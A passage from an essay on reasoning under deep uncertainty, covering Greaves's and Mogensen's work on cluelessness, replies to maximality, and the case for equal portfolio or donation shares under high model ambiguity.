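Indifference seems more reasonable for some kinds of ignorance than for others. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) distinguishes them by considering the distant effects of ordinary actions. If you help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay her, yourself and everyone you both meet. Some of those people will soon conceive children, and a delay of a few seconds will change which children they have. Those children will affect the world for centuries, and their total effect will almost certainly be much larger than the benefit to the old lady.

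The good and bad effects of an action probably won't cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, the expected size of the total is about 80, and it grows with the square root of the number of effects. We therefore can't be much more than 50% confident that helping an old lady has better consequences than not helping her.

Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that it doesn't prevent us from choosing well. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, the unforeseeable effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, so the choice depends on the benefit to the old lady.

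The argument depends on some form of the principle of indifference, and the philosopher James Lenman had rejected the argument for that reason. Greaves replies that the paradoxes refute only an unrestricted principle. We may not be able to state the right restriction yet, but we can recognise some cases in which indifference is correct, and this is one of them. The partition problem matters little here, because each story has one exact counterpart, obtained by swapping the two actions.

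Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to expect that one action will have better unforeseeable effects than another, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets to prevent deaths among young children. Researchers can estimate how many deaths the nets prevent, but saving children also changes the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside funding for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it.

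Swapping the two actions doesn't turn one of these arguments into the other. Greaves concludes that no plausible principle requires equal confidence in a claim and its negation just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

The same distinction applies to sources. Swapping the two leak sensors leaves our evidence unchanged, so it is reasonable to be indifferent about which is better. But if one geologist has spent thirty years in the mountains and the other has a modern laboratory, we have a different reason to trust each. Learning about their careers removes the symmetry without showing whose report should count for more. The mayor, who knew nothing about his experts, was closer to simple cluelessness than a better-informed mayor would have been, though his ignorance did not make the experts equally reliable.

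*Cluelessness* also considers why complex cases make people uncomfortable. Having to choose arbitrarily can't alone explain the discomfort, since Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay, could have picked either without worrying. Greaves suggests that in complex cases it may be indeterminate which actions are permissible. But she observes that choosing a career or raising taxes has the same structure, and few people are paralysed by these decisions, so she is unsure how deep the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is more serious than she thinks.

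### Mogensen's argument and the replies

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019 working paper; journal version 2021) applies the problem to people who want to do as much good as possible. It compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good may still have no reason to prefer the foundation.

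The argument combines imprecise probability with a rule called maximality. Under this rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value according to every probability function in the set. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct benefit of a donation is 100 for bednets and 1 for a wish, and that the indirect effects of the bednets have an expected value between −1,000 and 1,000. The total for the bednets is then between −900 and 1,100, so neither donation is better according to every function, and both are permissible.

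Someone who applied the principle of indifference to this range would take the midpoint, which is 100, and choose the bednets. But if the range for the indirect effects were −1,300 to 1,000, the midpoint for the total would be −50, and they would choose the wish. The evidence doesn't fix the ends of the range that precisely, so the choice would depend on where they happened to set them.

Maximality also has drawbacks, some of which Mogensen acknowledges. It can permit an option that is not the best under any function in the set. Suppose the first of three options yields 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise, the second yields 3 if it doesn't rain and nothing otherwise, and the third always yields 1. Whatever the probability of rain, the first or the second has an expected value of at least 1.5. But neither beats the third at every probability, so maximality permits all three. Arrangement D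 of the factory pumps was like the third option, but merging under all weights excludes it, so that method is stricter than maximality in this respect.

Several replies question the use of a set of probabilities. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, proposes that a clueless person has a single, fragile probability, which new evidence could easily change. This is the usual reply to Popper's penny. Under this proposal, someone who can't do more research still has to act on one number, perhaps without a good reason to choose it over another.

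*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to dividing probability functions sharply into those that belong in the set and those that don't. Plausibility comes in degrees, and a slightly stricter boundary would exclude the least plausible functions in the set. Yet under maximality, any one of those functions can prevent one option from ranking above another. This is a convincing objection to letting a single function block a ranking, but giving the functions different degrees of plausibility brings back the difficulty of justifying the weights.

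*What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?* is about what qualifies a function to be in the set. It might be enough that the evidence doesn't rule the function out, or we might need a positive reason to take it seriously. Vavova's two principles about disagreement differed in a similar way. The first standard makes the set very large, which leads to cluelessness almost everywhere and makes learning difficult. The second makes the set smaller, but we would have to say what counts as a positive reason.

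By contrast, Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, thinks Mogensen understates how uncertain we are. According to Buhler, we should be especially clueless about important considerations that nobody has thought of yet, and about what alien civilisations would do if humanity were not there. If so, the uncertainty is deep in the strongest sense, because we can't even list the possibilities we would have to be indifferent between.

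### Why caution can lead to equal shares

A rule that minimises the worst case can lead to equal weights even if we are certain that the sources are not equally reliable. Suppose that two unbiased forecasts have independent errors, with a variance of 1 for one forecast and 4 for the other, but we don't know which is which. If we give both a weight of 1/2, the variance of the combined error is (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25 either way. If we give one forecast a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the variance is 0.80 if the first forecast is the better one and 2.60 if it is the worse one. Equal weights keep the worst-case variance as low as possible, and we can choose them without believing that the forecasts are equally good or assigning probabilities to which one is better.

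Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, proved a more general result about dividing money among N assets. Their investor has an estimate of how the returns will be distributed but doesn't fully trust it. She therefore considers every distribution within some distance κ of the estimate, and chooses the portfolio whose risk is lowest in the worst case. For a large class of measures of risk, the worst case is

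estimated risk + C × κ × ‖w‖,

where C is a constant that depends on the measure of risk, and ‖w‖ is the length of the list of shares. In one version, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Because the shares must add up to 1, it is smallest when they are all equal. For two assets, it is about 0.71 if the investor divides her money equally and 1 if she puts everything in one of them.

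The penalty exists because the worst distribution is the one that does most damage to the investor's largest holdings. When κ is small, her estimate matters more, and when κ is large, the penalty does. As an invented example, suppose that she expects a return of 2% from one fund and 1% from another, can't bet against either, and wants the highest expected return in the worst case. With C = 1 and κ in percentage points, the best division is this:

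| κ | Share in the first fund | Share in the second fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 54% | 46% |

Her estimates are the same in every row, so she still expects the first fund to return twice as much as the second. The rows differ in how far she thinks those estimates could be wrong.

Pflug and colleagues also tested the result on weekly returns from 2007 to 2010 for seven indices, including American, European, Japanese and Chinese shares, government bonds and gold. When they measured risk by the average loss in the worst cases, a standard measure, equal division became exactly optimal once κ reached 0.026. With a measure that combines the expected loss and its standard deviation, the best portfolio quickly approached equal division but never quite reached it.

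The method used to measure distance still involves a kind of equality, since it treats an error about one asset the same as an error of equal size about any other. If the investor thought she could be wrong about the second fund by twice as much as about the first, the shares would approach 80% and 20% as κ grew. Equal shares therefore result from equal ignorance about each fund.

The case for equal weights also depends on what the investor doesn't know. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, note that investors can often estimate the returns of single assets accurately. If only the connections between the assets are unknown, the worst case is that they all fall together. Dividing the money then gives no protection, and a cautious investor does best to hold only the least risky asset.

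### How equal division performs

Equal division has a long history. Pflug and colleagues cite a fourth-century rabbi who advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third at hand. Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, divided his own pension contributions equally between bonds and shares to minimise his future regret.

In 2009, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal division with more sophisticated strategies, including several designed to reduce estimation error. According to Pflug and colleagues, equal division had a better return relative to risk than most of them, and also required less trading. None of the other strategies beat it consistently. DeMiguel and his co-authors attributed this to estimation error, which also helps to explain the success of simple averages of forecasts. Pflug and colleagues do not recommend equal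 division in general. They suggest that if it beats a sophisticated method, the investor should improve the statistical model or choose a more robust criterion.

Equal division also violates a condition like Milnor's, because the result depends on how many options there are. If a pension plan offers one bond fund and one share fund, someone who divides their money equally has 50% in shares. If the plan offers three share funds instead of one, they have 75%. In experiments in 2001, Benartzi and Thaler found that people who were offered more share funds put more of their money into shares. Huberman and Jiang later studied real American pension plans and found that about two-thirds of participants divided their money equally, but found no statistical evidence that participants put more into shares when offered more share funds.

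*Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the result to donors who face complex cluelessness. If all the options are similarly ambiguous, a cautious donor should divide their money roughly equally among them. Doing nothing is one option, so it should get only one share. This is a reasonable argument against giving up, but the donor still has to decide what counts as one option. Bednets get a third of the money if the options are bednets, wishes and doing nothing, but two-thirds if the donor lists four bednet organisations separately.

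The mayor could not have followed this advice if he had to choose between building a retaining wall and moving people out of the houses, because half a wall may protect nobody. An investor, by contrast, can put half of her money in each of two funds.
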